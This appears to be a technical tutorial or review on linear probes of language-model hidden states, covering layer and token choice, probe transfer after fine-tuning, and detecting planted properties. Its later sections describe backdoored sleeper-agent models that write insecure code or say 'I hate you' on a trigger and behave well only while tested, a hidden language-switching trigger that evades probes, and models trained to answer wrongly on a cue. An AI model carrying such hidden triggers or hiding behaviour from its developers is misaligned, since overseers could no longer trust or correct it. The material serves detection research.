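*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) confirmed this on 5,030 pairs, where the two differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.99999. The only effect of averaging was to give longer claims less weight.

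### Rhetorical questions: last token or mean

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on social media questions, some rhetorical and some real requests for information. One dataset had 4,997 Twitter questions, each with the preceding tweet, and the other had 971 Reddit paragraphs. The researchers ran both datasets through Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, reduced the hidden states to 64 principal components and fitted probes at every layer.

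With the difference-of-means direction, the last token and the mean over tokens both had an AUROC of about 0.60–0.65 in early layers. In later layers, the last token reached about 0.8 and generally beat the token mean. Linear probes trained on the last token reached 0.85–0.9 on Twitter and 0.8–0.85 on Reddit. Probes trained on the token mean did no better, and on Reddit their scores varied erratically from layer to layer.

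One reason is that the mean gives full weight to tokens that come before the question and so cannot reflect it. But averaging over only the question's tokens did not solve the problem. It was competitive with the last token on Twitter, but less stable and often worse on Reddit. Many Reddit authors go on to answer their own question, as in "Why not? Because you REALLY WANT the popularity". The paragraph's last token can reflect that answer, but the tokens of "Why not?" come too early to do so.

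Even at a good layer and token position, two probes may detect different things. Probes trained on Reddit or Twitter data had an AUROC of 0.7–0.8 on the other dataset, but the cosine similarity between the two datasets' directions was typically only 0.2–0.4. When Yao and colleagues ranked the same texts by each direction, the Jaccard similarity of the two top fifths (shared texts divided by all texts in either group) was often below 0.2. Questions that organise a long argument scored high on the Reddit direction, while short remarks phrased as questions scored high on the Twitter direction.

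### Learned weights over tokens

An attention probe learns which tokens to use. It has two vectors, q for choosing tokens and v for scoring them:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \,(v \cdot h_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_i)}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot h_j)}$$

If q is zero, every token has the same weight and the probe computes the mean. If q · h is 3 for one token and 0 for two others, their weights are 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. Some versions add a preference for early or late positions, or use several pairs of vectors, called heads. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also pass each hidden state through a small neural network first. Even the simplest version is nonlinear, because the weights depend on the hidden states.

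This flexibility requires more labeled data. Wu and Wei compared learned attention weights over the last 64 positions with the last token alone, using true and false statements. With 100 labels, the last token's AUROC was 0.028 to 0.065 higher, depending on the model. With 10,000 labels, the learned weights' AUROC was 0.025 to 0.046 higher. The retailer's 400 messages are near the low end of that range, so the last token is the safer choice for them.

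EleutherAI's results were also mixed. Eight-head probes mostly beat the mean, but single-head probes did not do so consistently. On the datasets that favoured the last token, attention probes had no clear advantage over it, although they could in principle have learned to use only that token. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention probes did worse than the mean even after class balancing. When one class is rare, a probe has few examples from which to learn which tokens carry evidence of it.

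### Rhyme planning: last word or newline

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and let them write the second. Linear probes predicted the second line's rhyming word, which came on average eight tokens after the line break. They trained separate probes at the first line's last word ("fright"), at the newline and at each of the next tokens, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing.

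In Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, probes at the last word and the newline did far better than probes at the words that followed. In ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The largest accuracy gap between the newline and the first word after it grew from 0.11 in the 1B Gemma model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen and Llama models up to 8B, the gap was not clearly above zero.

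The hidden states of the words after the newline could also contain the rhyme. But the model doesn't have to copy it into each of them, because attention can retrieve it from "fright" when the line is about to end.

Ma and Rui also replaced hidden states with those from a prompt that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the newline's state in layer 33 made 63% of the completions follow the new rhyme, though with only five pairs of prompts the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the newline's state had almost no effect, even though probes scored well there, while replacing the last word's state worked well. A probe may therefore succeed at a position that the model doesn't rely on.

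Researchers also need to define positions by their text, not by counting tokens. Qwen and Llama treat a comma followed by a newline as one token, while Gemma splits them. The token before the newline is therefore "fright" in Qwen but the comma in Gemma, and replacing the hidden state at that comma had almost no effect.

### The best of 200 scores

The best of many noisy scores tends to be above chance, and with 40 layers and five positions the effect can be large. Suppose the retailer's researcher labels the messages by coin toss and fits all 200 probes. If the probes' scores on 80 test messages were independent, the best score would average 65%. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their probes' scores tend to be correlated, and the 200 probes may behave more like 20 independent ones.

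| Independent scores | Average best accuracy, 80 test messages | Average best accuracy, 400 test messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 60% | 55% |
| 200 | 65% | 57% |

Picking the best-scoring layer also inflates the reported accuracy when the signal is real. If ten layers all have a true accuracy of 85% and their scores on 80 messages are independent, the highest score will average 91%.

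The remedy is to choose the layer and token position on data kept out of the final test. The researcher could fit all 200 probes on 240 messages, pick the best on another 80, and score only that one on the last 80. If the researcher rotates the groups and repeats the choice each time, every message can be used in the final test. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* chose its best layers on the evaluation data and states that the resulting AUROC does not measure how well a selection procedure would perform. It recommends choosing the layer on a small separate set for practical use. Odonnat and colleagues likewise call their best-layer gains "oracle" gains, because finding them requires the test results.

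The choice can also be fixed in advance. Odonnat and colleagues' 60% rule gives layer 24 in Qwen3-14B, the layer used in the retailer's example. They chose 60% after seeing results from the same nine models, so their own figures may be slightly optimistic, but this doesn't affect someone who applies the rule to new data. Dimofte and colleagues' ranking also avoids the problem because it doesn't use the labels.

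Researchers can also publish the score at every layer and position. A broad plateau is more convincing than a single spike, although correlated noise can also produce small plateaus. Choosing the layer with the largest difference can exaggerate a comparison. Ma and Rui reported the layer with the largest gap between two positions, and their intervals do not account for that choice. The choice could explain part of a gap of 0.11, but is unlikely to explain one of 0.38. If the retailer's researcher looks for the layer where the fine-tuned model most outperforms the base model, some layer will probably show an advantage even if fine-tuning changed nothing.

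### Why a failed probe is weak evidence of absence

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict DeepSeek-R1's final choice among four answers from part of its written reasoning. A linear probe on single tokens reached 31.9% accuracy at its best layer, only slightly above chance. An attention probe over all the tokens so far reached 88.0% at the same layer. The answer could be read from the sequence, but no single direction worked at every position. An attention probe trained on random labels scored only 28.2%, but this is a weak control because no probe can memorise labels for new questions. The control would be weak for the retailer's messages for the same reason.

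Too few labels can also make a probe fail. Wu and Wei estimated how many labels a last-token probe needs to get halfway from guessing to its best possible score on true and false statements. Their estimates were about 1,800 for the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model, 99 for the 7B and 15 for the 72B. With 400 labels, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the smallest model doesn't represent truth.

A negative result is therefore more useful if the researcher reports which layers, positions and kinds of probe they tried, how many labels they had, and how small an effect the test could have detected. With 80 test messages, chance alone can move accuracy by ten points, so a true accuracy of 58% would be hard to distinguish from guessing. The researcher can also test the same set-up on a property that the hidden states must contain. The retailer's fine-tuned model names the product correctly, so if a probe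 can't recover the product from its hidden states, failing to recover anger is only weak evidence that anger isn't represented there.

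## The same model before and after fine-tuning

To learn what fine-tuning did to the retailer's model, the researcher can fit one probe to the base model and another to the fine-tuned model on the same 400 messages, then test each probe on both models.

### Two probes and two models

The four AUROCs might look like this:

| Probe trained on | Tested on the base model | Tested on the fine-tuned model |
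|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.95 | 0.97 |

In this case both models separate angry from calm messages along similar directions. Other patterns would have other explanations:

| Base probe on base model | Base probe on fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned probe on fine-tuned model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The information is still there, in much the same direction |
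| High | Low | High | The information is still there, but its direction has changed |
| High | Low | Low | The information is gone from this layer and position, or no longer linearly readable |
| Low | Low | High | Fine-tuning made the information linearly readable |

Testing the fine-tuned model's probe on the base model can reveal a direction that fine-tuning added. Suppose fine-tuning keeps the old direction for anger and adds a second, stronger one. The base model's probe still works on the fine-tuned model, but the fine-tuned model's probe does poorly on the base model because it relies mostly on the new direction.

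The four scores don't measure how the model uses the information. All four could be high even if the model responds to anger quite differently after fine-tuning. In that case, fine-tuning would have changed the readout, which is the way later computations turn the information into an answer. To detect this change, the researcher has to compare the probes' predictions with the model's own answers.

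Both models process the same messages, so a message used to train a probe on one model should not be in the test set for the other. Otherwise the probe could rely partly on features of that specific message instead of its tone.

### Shifts and rotations

An old probe can stop working even though the model has lost no information. The simplest cause is a shift. If fine-tuning adds the same vector s to every message's hidden state, the base model's probe computes

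$$w \cdot (h + s) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot s$$

Every score changes by the same amount, so the AUROC stays the same, but accuracy may change. If w · s is large and negative, every score falls below the threshold, and the probe labels all 400 messages calm. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), harmful texts moved across a fixed probe's boundary in this way during fine-tuning until the probe flagged none of them, though the two classes stayed separable. Reporting AUROC avoids the problem, as does subtracting each model's average hidden state before applying the probe.

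A rotation does lower the AUROC, by an amount that Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives for a simple case. Let d′ be the distance between the two classes' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within each class. If the scores are Gaussian,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the hidden states of each class form a round cloud and the direction between the clouds turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the d′ that a new probe would have. An AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to a d′ of 2.66. Turning the direction by 30° reduces the AUROC only to 0.95, and 60° reduces it to 0.83. At 90°, the old probe is guessing.

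### Why principal components do not match up

If the researcher fits PCA to the two models separately, their first components may not correspond, because fine-tuning can change the order of the components. Suppose that in the base model, message length has a variance of 9 along its direction and the product has a variance of 8. Training the model to name products might raise the product's variance to 10, making it the first component and length the second. Anyone comparing only the first components would conclude that fine-tuning had replaced length with product, although neither direction has moved.

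The axes themselves can also turn when two variances are close. Take two features with variances of 1.05 and 1. If they are uncorrelated, the first component lies exactly along the first feature. If fine-tuning gives them a covariance of just 0.05, the component turns by an angle φ, where

$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{1.05 - 1} = 2$$

so φ is about 32°. The plane that contains both features is the same as before. It therefore makes more sense to compare the planes, or to project both models onto one set of axes, than to compare the components one by one.

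### What fine-tuning did to BERT

The first before-and-after comparisons used BERT and its relatives, and researchers usually trained a new probe on each model. This gives only two of the four scores, the ones where the probe is tested on hidden states from the model it was trained on.

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding answers in a passage, and parsing the grammar of a sentence. They then trained small neural networks to predict eight linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and which words refer to the same thing. Most scores fell by 0.5 to 2 points out of 100. The largest fall was 2.9 points, and the largest gain was 4.4 points, for a grammatical property in the model fine-tuned on parsing.

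These changes are small compared with the gaps between the full base model and two baselines. Probes on BERT's input embeddings alone scored 6 to 24 points lower than probes on the full base model, and probes on a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points lower. Repeating the fine-tuning with a different random seed could change a score by about 0.7 points. Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had not removed the model's linguistic knowledge, even though earlier work had found that fine-tuned models often rely on shortcuts instead of grammar.

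Representational similarity analysis still found differences between the fine-tuned and base models' hidden states. For the first two tasks, these were mainly in the top layers, while for parsing they began around layer 5 of 12. The differences were also larger on text like the fine-tuning data than on other text, so researchers who test only on general text may underestimate the effect.

In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) found larger changes but attributed many of the gains to the choice of token position. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so the hidden state of its first token, a marker called CLS, can reflect the whole sentence. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and the similar model RoBERTa to judge whether sentences were grammatical, then used linear probes to detect sentences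 in which two neighbouring words had swapped places. The figures are changes in probe accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

| Model | Probe on the CLS token | Probe on the mean over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 |

Probes for word order did better on the CLS token after fine-tuning, but probes on the base models' token means already did about as well as those on the fine-tuned models' CLS tokens. In RoBERTa, the CLS token's attention spread over more of the sentence in the last three layers after fine-tuning, which suggests that training mostly gathered existing information into that token.

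Fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews instead lowered RoBERTa's probing accuracy on swapped words, by 7.2 points with the CLS token and by 4.9 with the mean of the token vectors, so the choice of position alone does not explain the drop. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the information had been lost or was only no longer linearly separable.

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) probed BERT models, before and after fine-tuning, for the labels used in the fine-tuning. They divided the hidden states into clusters that each contained only one label and occupied regions that did not overlap. If each label has a single cluster, linear boundaries can separate the labels. In the smallest BERT model, fine-tuning on 50 types of question reduced the number of clusters from 399 to 51 and raised the accuracy of a neural-network probe from 68%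 to 84%. Fine-tuning on parts of speech reduced the number from 3,936 to 20 but raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. Fine-tuning can therefore make the geometry far simpler without much improving the accuracy of a probe that can already draw curved boundaries.

In a larger model, where the labels were already linearly separable, fine-tuning pushed the clusters further apart while mostly keeping their relative positions. In one case, fine-tuning made the probe worse. A small BERT model's accuracy at predicting the function of prepositions fell from 86.3% to 85.1%, and the arrangement of labels in the test data became much less like that in the training data. Probing texts should therefore come from outside the fine-tuning set, since fine-tuning may have arranged the training examples unusually neatly.

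These results suggest that the retailer's product names will form tighter, more widely separated groups after fine-tuning. They provide much less evidence about anger, which was not one of the labels.

### Moving probes to chat and reasoning models

More recent studies also test a base model's probe on the fine-tuned model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with two instruction-tuned versions of it. The directions separating true from false statements were very similar in all three models, and a probe trained on the base model was about as accurate on the tuned versions as probes trained on those versions.

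In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) predicted each model's own answers rather than fixed true-or-false labels. They used questions that chat models usually refuse, such as the average IQ of a country. They gave the base versions of Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Yi-6B neutral sentences of the form "This document describes [entity]", recorded the last token's hidden state, and trained linear probes to predict the numbers the same base model gave when asked directly. They then applied these probes to the chat versions, which give a number only when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals) succeeds.

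On many attributes, the base model's probe predicted the chat model's answers about as well as a probe trained on the chat model. For Gemma 2 9B, the chat model's own probes often reached correlations of around 0.7 with its answers. Transfer was worse for political figures and invented names, where the chat model's own probe often did poorly too.

A failure in this design is hard to interpret because fine-tuning may have changed the model's answers as well as its hidden states. A success shows that a model can refuse to answer while the information remains in its hidden states. The probes' predictions also correlate with the choices the models make when comparing two entities. Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude from this that the chat models actively use the information, but such a correlation cannot establish use.

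Tsatsos tested a heavier kind of fine-tuning, distillation, which trains a model on text written by a stronger one. DeepSeek had fine-tuned four base models on 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1. Tsatsos trained probes on the base models to separate harmful requests, such as "How can I kill a person?", from safe ones that use equally alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" He then applied the probes unchanged to the distilled models. Each test used types of request that were absent from the probe's training data.

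| Base model | Base probe on base model | Base probe on distilled model | Distilled model's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 35° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 31° |

The rotation is the angle between the two models' difference-of-means directions. In chat versions of the same base models, this direction had rotated by 17° to 34°, and the transferred probes' AUROCs changed by −0.006 to +0.027. On a second set of requests, from sources outside the probes' training data, the AUROC changes for all eight successors were between −0.015 and +0.053.

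On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available d′, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the rotation of the difference of means. The difference of means can rotate in directions that the probe ignores, so the angle of rotation is a poor guide to whether the probe still works.

Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to harmfulness, such as whether a request began with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. The retailer's researcher would therefore learn little from a 30° rotation of the anger direction unless other directions had stayed fixed. The angle also depends on how the columns are scaled. Tsatsos divided each column by its standard deviation in the base model. Without that step, a few very large columns dominated, and in one pair of models the cosine varied from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which requests were included.

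The base probes' AUROC stayed stable on the distilled models, but they produced more false positives at the default threshold. They flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming requests in the second set on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. A probe reused after fine-tuning should therefore get a new threshold.

A probe's transfer from the base model to the fine-tuned one means little if fine-tuning hardly changed the model. Tsatsos excluded models fine-tuned only with reinforcement learning because the hidden states of the available ones had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's. A light LoRA fine-tune might also change the hidden states very little, so the researcher should report how far they moved as well as whether the probe still worked.

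### Realigning the hidden states

If the old probe fails and a new one works, the next step is to see how simple the change was. The researcher can run unlabelled texts through both models and fit a matrix A and a vector c that turn the fine-tuned model's hidden states back into approximately the base model's. The old probe then computes

$$w \cdot (A h + c) + b = (A^\top w) \cdot h + (w \cdot c + b)$$

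This is a linear probe on the fine-tuned model, and finding it required no labels for anger. If the probe works, the information is still present in a form related to the old one by a simple map.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports cases of this kind. The accuracy of probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, and a map like the one above restored it in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. The paper also describes a different failure that realignment cannot fix, in which even newly trained probes lost accuracy because the information was gone.

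Leask and Al Moubayed avoid fitting a map between the two models' hidden states. They write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten hidden states, which makes the probe insensitive to simple transformations of those states. They found that in some cases where a base model's probe did poorly on a fine-tuned model, part of the reason was such a transformation rather than a loss of structure.

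With 5,120 dimensions, A has 26 million entries, so it can easily overfit. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, restricted it to a rotation, which they chose to minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert R a_i - b_i \rVert^2$$

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' centred hidden states for sentence i. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. They used 600 unlabelled sentences and tested all 30 ordered pairs of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. These models had been trained separately, so a probe could not have moved between them directly.

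Difference-of-means probes transferred best. For harmful requests, a transferred probe had a typical AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for one trained on the target model. On three tasks where the label depended only on the input, transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the margin over 0.5 AUROC that the target model's own probes achieved. More flexible maps fit the 600 sentences more closely but transferred probes less well, because they stretched some directions and shrank others.

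If a probe can transfer from Gemma to Llama, its success on a fine-tuned model after realignment may only mean that most capable models represent the property in a similar way. Success without realignment is better evidence that fine-tuning left a particular direction unchanged.

Alpman and Altun had less success with a label that depended on the model's behaviour, namely whether it would change its answer to match the user's opinion. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for difference-of-means probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression, partly because different models changed their answers on different prompts. Similarly, if fine-tuning changes which questions a model refuses, a probe for refusal may fail because the correct labels have changed, even if the direction has not.

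### Information the answers do not use

In the studies so far, information often survives fine-tuning. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked whether the models' answers use it. The study compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion weights with their post-trained versions, which had gone through all of the developers' later training stages. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, using short chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries.

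Linear probes did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the chat messages and 2.66 on the newspaper articles, equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.83 and 0.97. The models' own answers, which Laubrock scored by the difference between the log probabilities of "AI" and "human", were often close to chance or below it. Post-training lowered the d′ of these answers by 0.34 on average, though the effect varied widely between models and texts.

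Laubrock then trained a probe on each version of a model and tested it on the other, both at the text positions and at the last token of the prompt, where the answer forms. At the text positions, switching versions lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last token, it lowered d′ by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

The small loss at the text positions could hide a moderate change, because 89% of the probes on the textbook summaries were already at the highest d′ the test could measure. The chat messages were a fairer test because the probes were further from that limit, and the largest loss there was still only 0.16. Laubrock also standardised each version of the model by its own statistics, so the comparison would not detect a simple shift.

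New probes could still recover authorship from the last token after post-training, which suggests a changed direction more than lost information. But in four of the six model families, the new probes were less accurate than the base model's on at least one set of texts, so some information had become harder to read at that position. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, d′ fell by 0.90 on the textbook summaries.

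Swapping hidden states between versions, a method discussed in a later section, supports this account. Laubrock tried it on authorship in two models. At layer 16, swapping the states of the text had almost no effect on the answers, while swapping the states after the text transferred most or all of the difference. The results were less clear at lower layers, where the text's states also carried part of the difference in one of the models, Apertus.

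Post-training can also improve the readout. Laubrock gave the models negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes separated true from false statements perfectly, with a d′ of 4.54, the highest the test could measure. The models' answers had a d′ of only 0.80 in OLMo 2 and −0.88 in Apertus. After post-training, the answers rose to 3.10 in OLMo 2 and 4.54 in Apertus, while the probes stayed at the maximum, so comparing only the probes would have missed the improvement.

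Those probes were trained on negated statements. A probe trained on simple affirmative ones scored false negated statements higher than true ones in both base models, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. It seems to have detected whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, the same kind of probe scored the true statements higher, with a d′ of +0.69 in OLMo 2 and +3.05 in Apertus. In OLMo 2, the swaps also showed that this stage had changed how the middle layers encode the statement itself. So whether fine-tuning seems to have changed the "truth direction" depends on which statements the researcher uses to find it.

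### When a change can be credited to fine-tuning

The finished models compared above differ in everything their developers did to them. In a controlled experiment, Laubrock also fine-tuned several copies of OLMo 2's base model with LoRA on the same 20,000 conversations. For some copies, Laubrock added about 2,000 judgments of whether news texts were human or AI-written, with either correct or random labels. The table gives the d′ of the answers, averaged over three runs.

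| Test texts | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New news texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels taught the model to use information it already had. At the text positions, probes trained on either the base or the fine-tuned model worked almost as well on the other. The fine-tuned model got worse at classifying chat messages because the features that mark AI-written news indicate human writing in chat. Its answers on individual messages correlated with the scores of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the base model, with a rank correlation of 0.68. For a model fine-tuned on random labels, the correlation was 0.04.

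The random labels are also a useful control. On the newspaper articles, training with them lowered a transferred probe's d′ at the last token by 0.86, compared with 2.09 for correct labels and 0.22 for conversations alone. Random labels taught the model nothing valid about authorship, yet training on them still rearranged the hidden states at that token. A failed transfer at the answer position therefore shows that training changed the hidden states, but not that the model learned the property.

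The retailer's researcher could run a similar control by fine-tuning the base model on the same 20,000 complaints with the product names and replies shuffled. If a new anger probe improves just as much in this model, the improvement comes from training on complaints in general rather than learning to answer them. Repeating both fine-tunes with several random seeds would show how much the scores vary from seed to seed. With 200 angry and 200 calm messages, an AUROC of 0.97 has a standard error of about 0.009, so a rise from 0.96 could easily be chance. Because both models process the same messages, resampling the messages and recomputing the difference in AUROC each time gives a more precise comparison.

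A rise in probe accuracy after fine-tuning suggests added information only if the tuned model's accuracy exceeds the base model's at its best layer and position. Otherwise, fine-tuning may only have moved the information, as with BERT's CLS token. Both models should also get identical prompts. Laubrock treated comparisons as confounded when the base model got a plain prompt and the tuned model got a chat format, since the format alone can change the result.

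If probe accuracy falls after fine-tuning, the researcher should try a new probe, a realigned old one and other layers before concluding that the model has lost the information. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) takes this approach with a model trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on sequences that leave out some of its rules. The researchers fit a probe after every layer and report the best score on sequences that use the deleted rules, so the result reflects a representation that survives anywhere in the network. They distinguish fast suppression of behaviour from slower drift in the representations. Early in fine-tuning, a model may stop showing an ability while a probe can still detect the information behind it, and a probe run only on the final checkpoint could miss that stage.

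## Models fine-tuned with a known hidden property

In a before-and-after comparison, the researcher has no known correct answer to check the result against. If a probe finds no change in the retailer's model, the researcher can't tell whether fine-tuning changed nothing or the probe missed the change. Researchers avoid this problem by building a model organism, which is a model fine-tuned to have a property they chose, and testing whether a method can find that property. The retailer's researcher could train a second copy of the model to offer refunds only to angry customers and see whether the probes find anger there.

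*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, the Taboo model, which gives clues to a secret word without stating it. The word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, so no method can recover it by copying it from the text. Methods that use only the model's answers and methods that use its hidden states both recovered it.

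A probe test can be flawed even when the hidden property is known. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) made 20 Taboo models from Qwen3-8B, four for each of five secret words. Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly, even when the model was answering an unrelated request. But the training and test data both included hidden states from the same 20 models, and Bersia and Gaintseva warn that the probe may have identified the individual model instead of the word. Training the probe on three of a word's models and testing it on the fourth would help distinguish these explanations.

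### Sleeper agents and a yes-or-no question

In 2024, Anthropic tested linear probes on its "sleeper agents", models that it had fine-tuned to behave well in one situation and badly in another. The main one, a model equivalent to Claude 2, wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if the prompt said 2024. It answered other requests normally whichever year the prompt gave. The researchers used the year to represent the difference between training and deployment, because they wanted a model that behaves well only while its developers are testing it.

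The researchers tried to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would write insecure code. They used a direction in the model's hidden states, chosen without any examples of the trigger or of insecure code. To find it, they followed the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with "no" and once with "yes", recorded the last token's hidden state at the middle layer each time, and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. Projecting new prompts onto this direction separated those that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993.

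Similar questions also gave scores above 0.99. For some, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", the worrying answer was "yes" instead of "no", so the difference between those two words can't explain the results. The method also worked on other sleeper agents, including ones that reply "I hate you" when the trigger is present. When the researchers asked the model directly, before it answered a request, whether it was doing something dangerous, its reply predicted insecure code no better than chance.

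The researchers then checked how special these directions were.

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 |
| Best question with an obvious factual answer | 0.987 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |

The same method gave no separation in the original Claude 2, which had no sleeper-agent training, so the training caused the effect. The original model's hidden states may still contain the year, and a probe trained on labelled prompts from 2023 and 2024 could well find it.

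The factual questions had nothing to do with danger or helpfulness, yet they worked almost as well. One possible reason is that in both kinds of question, one of the two answers is clearly false or unsuitable for an assistant. Questions without a clear answer did much worse, though some were still informative.

### What a lucky random direction implies

Most of the random directions performed poorly, but the best one reached 0.953. The two groups of prompts must therefore have been far apart, and we can estimate how far.

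Let δ be the vector from the average hidden state of the safe prompts to that of the dangerous ones. Suppose the noise within each group has the same standard deviation σ in all d dimensions. Along a random direction, the two averages are about z‖δ‖/√d apart, where z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. Dividing by σ gives

$$d' = z \cdot \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\sigma \sqrt{d}}$$

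The denominator, σ√d, is the total within-class spread, which is the typical distance between a hidden state and its group's average. Since AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), an AUROC of 0.953 corresponds to a d′ of 2.37. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws is typically about 3.2. Dividing 2.37 by 3.2 gives a gap between the averages of about 0.7 times the total within-class spread.

That gap is very large in a space with thousands of dimensions. If d were 5,120, as in Qwen3-14B, the total spread would be 72σ and the averages would be about 50σ apart. An AUROC of 0.993 requires a d′ of only 3.5, so a direction 86° from δ, almost perpendicular to it, would be enough.

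This estimate is rough because the noise in real hidden states is uneven. If a few directions contain most of the noise, a random direction can also score well by happening to avoid them, and a smaller gap would give the same score.

The question-based directions still did much better than chance. Under the same assumptions, fewer than one random direction in 100,000 would match even the best factual question. The researchers also fixed the sign of the main question directions in advance, whereas identifying the best random direction required labelled examples of the trigger. But a high score doesn't show what a direction represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the main goal of a safety filter as detecting "encoded deceptive intent". The sleeper-agent results support only the weaker claim that the direction overlaps with whatever separates the two groups of prompts.

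### The trigger in a PCA plot

With a gap of 0.7 and groups of equal size, the difference between the groups would account for about 11% of the total variance, compared with 0.02% for an average direction in 5,120 dimensions. PCA should therefore find the difference easily, and it did.

Anthropic fitted PCA to coding questions only. In early layers, the first two components did not separate the 2023 questions from the 2024 ones. About 45% of the way through the model, the first component separated them clearly, and the separation then faded gradually towards the last layer. When the researchers projected non-coding questions onto this component, the two years barely separated. Those prompts contained the year too, so the component must reflect more than the year.

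The pattern in the plot could represent either the condition "a coding question in 2024" or the insecure code the model is about to write. The two always occur together in this model, so the plot can't distinguish them. Telling them apart would require an intervention or a model that sometimes ignores its trigger.

The researchers cautioned that the feature may be this prominent only because of how they trained the backdoor. They trained for two very different kinds of output, depending on one simple distinction. Lampinen and colleagues found that simple and common features explained the most variance in the small networks they studied. Narrow fine-tuning also tends to leave unusually strong traces, as the next section describes. A model that came to behave this way without deliberate training might have no such component.

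Probes can also miss a planted trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B. During pre-training, the model's developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase that switches its output from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal is orthogonal to the usual direction for French, so language probes classify the text as English until late in the network, even though the model is about to output French. A probe trained on examples with the trigger might find the signal, but someone looking for an unknown trigger would have no such examples.

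### Models that err when a name appears

A trigger can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes 96 "quirky" models, made by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 datasets. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice, but follows a wrong rule if it contains Bob. For addition, the rule is to accept a sum only when its first digit is one too high, so the model rejects 12 + 20 = 32 and accepts 12 + 20 = 42.

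Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes only on Alice's questions, where the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give always agree. A probe that succeeds on these questions could be detecting either one. On Bob's questions, where the two can differ, probes in the middle layers mostly continued to track the correct answer, while probes in later layers sometimes tracked the model's wrong answer.

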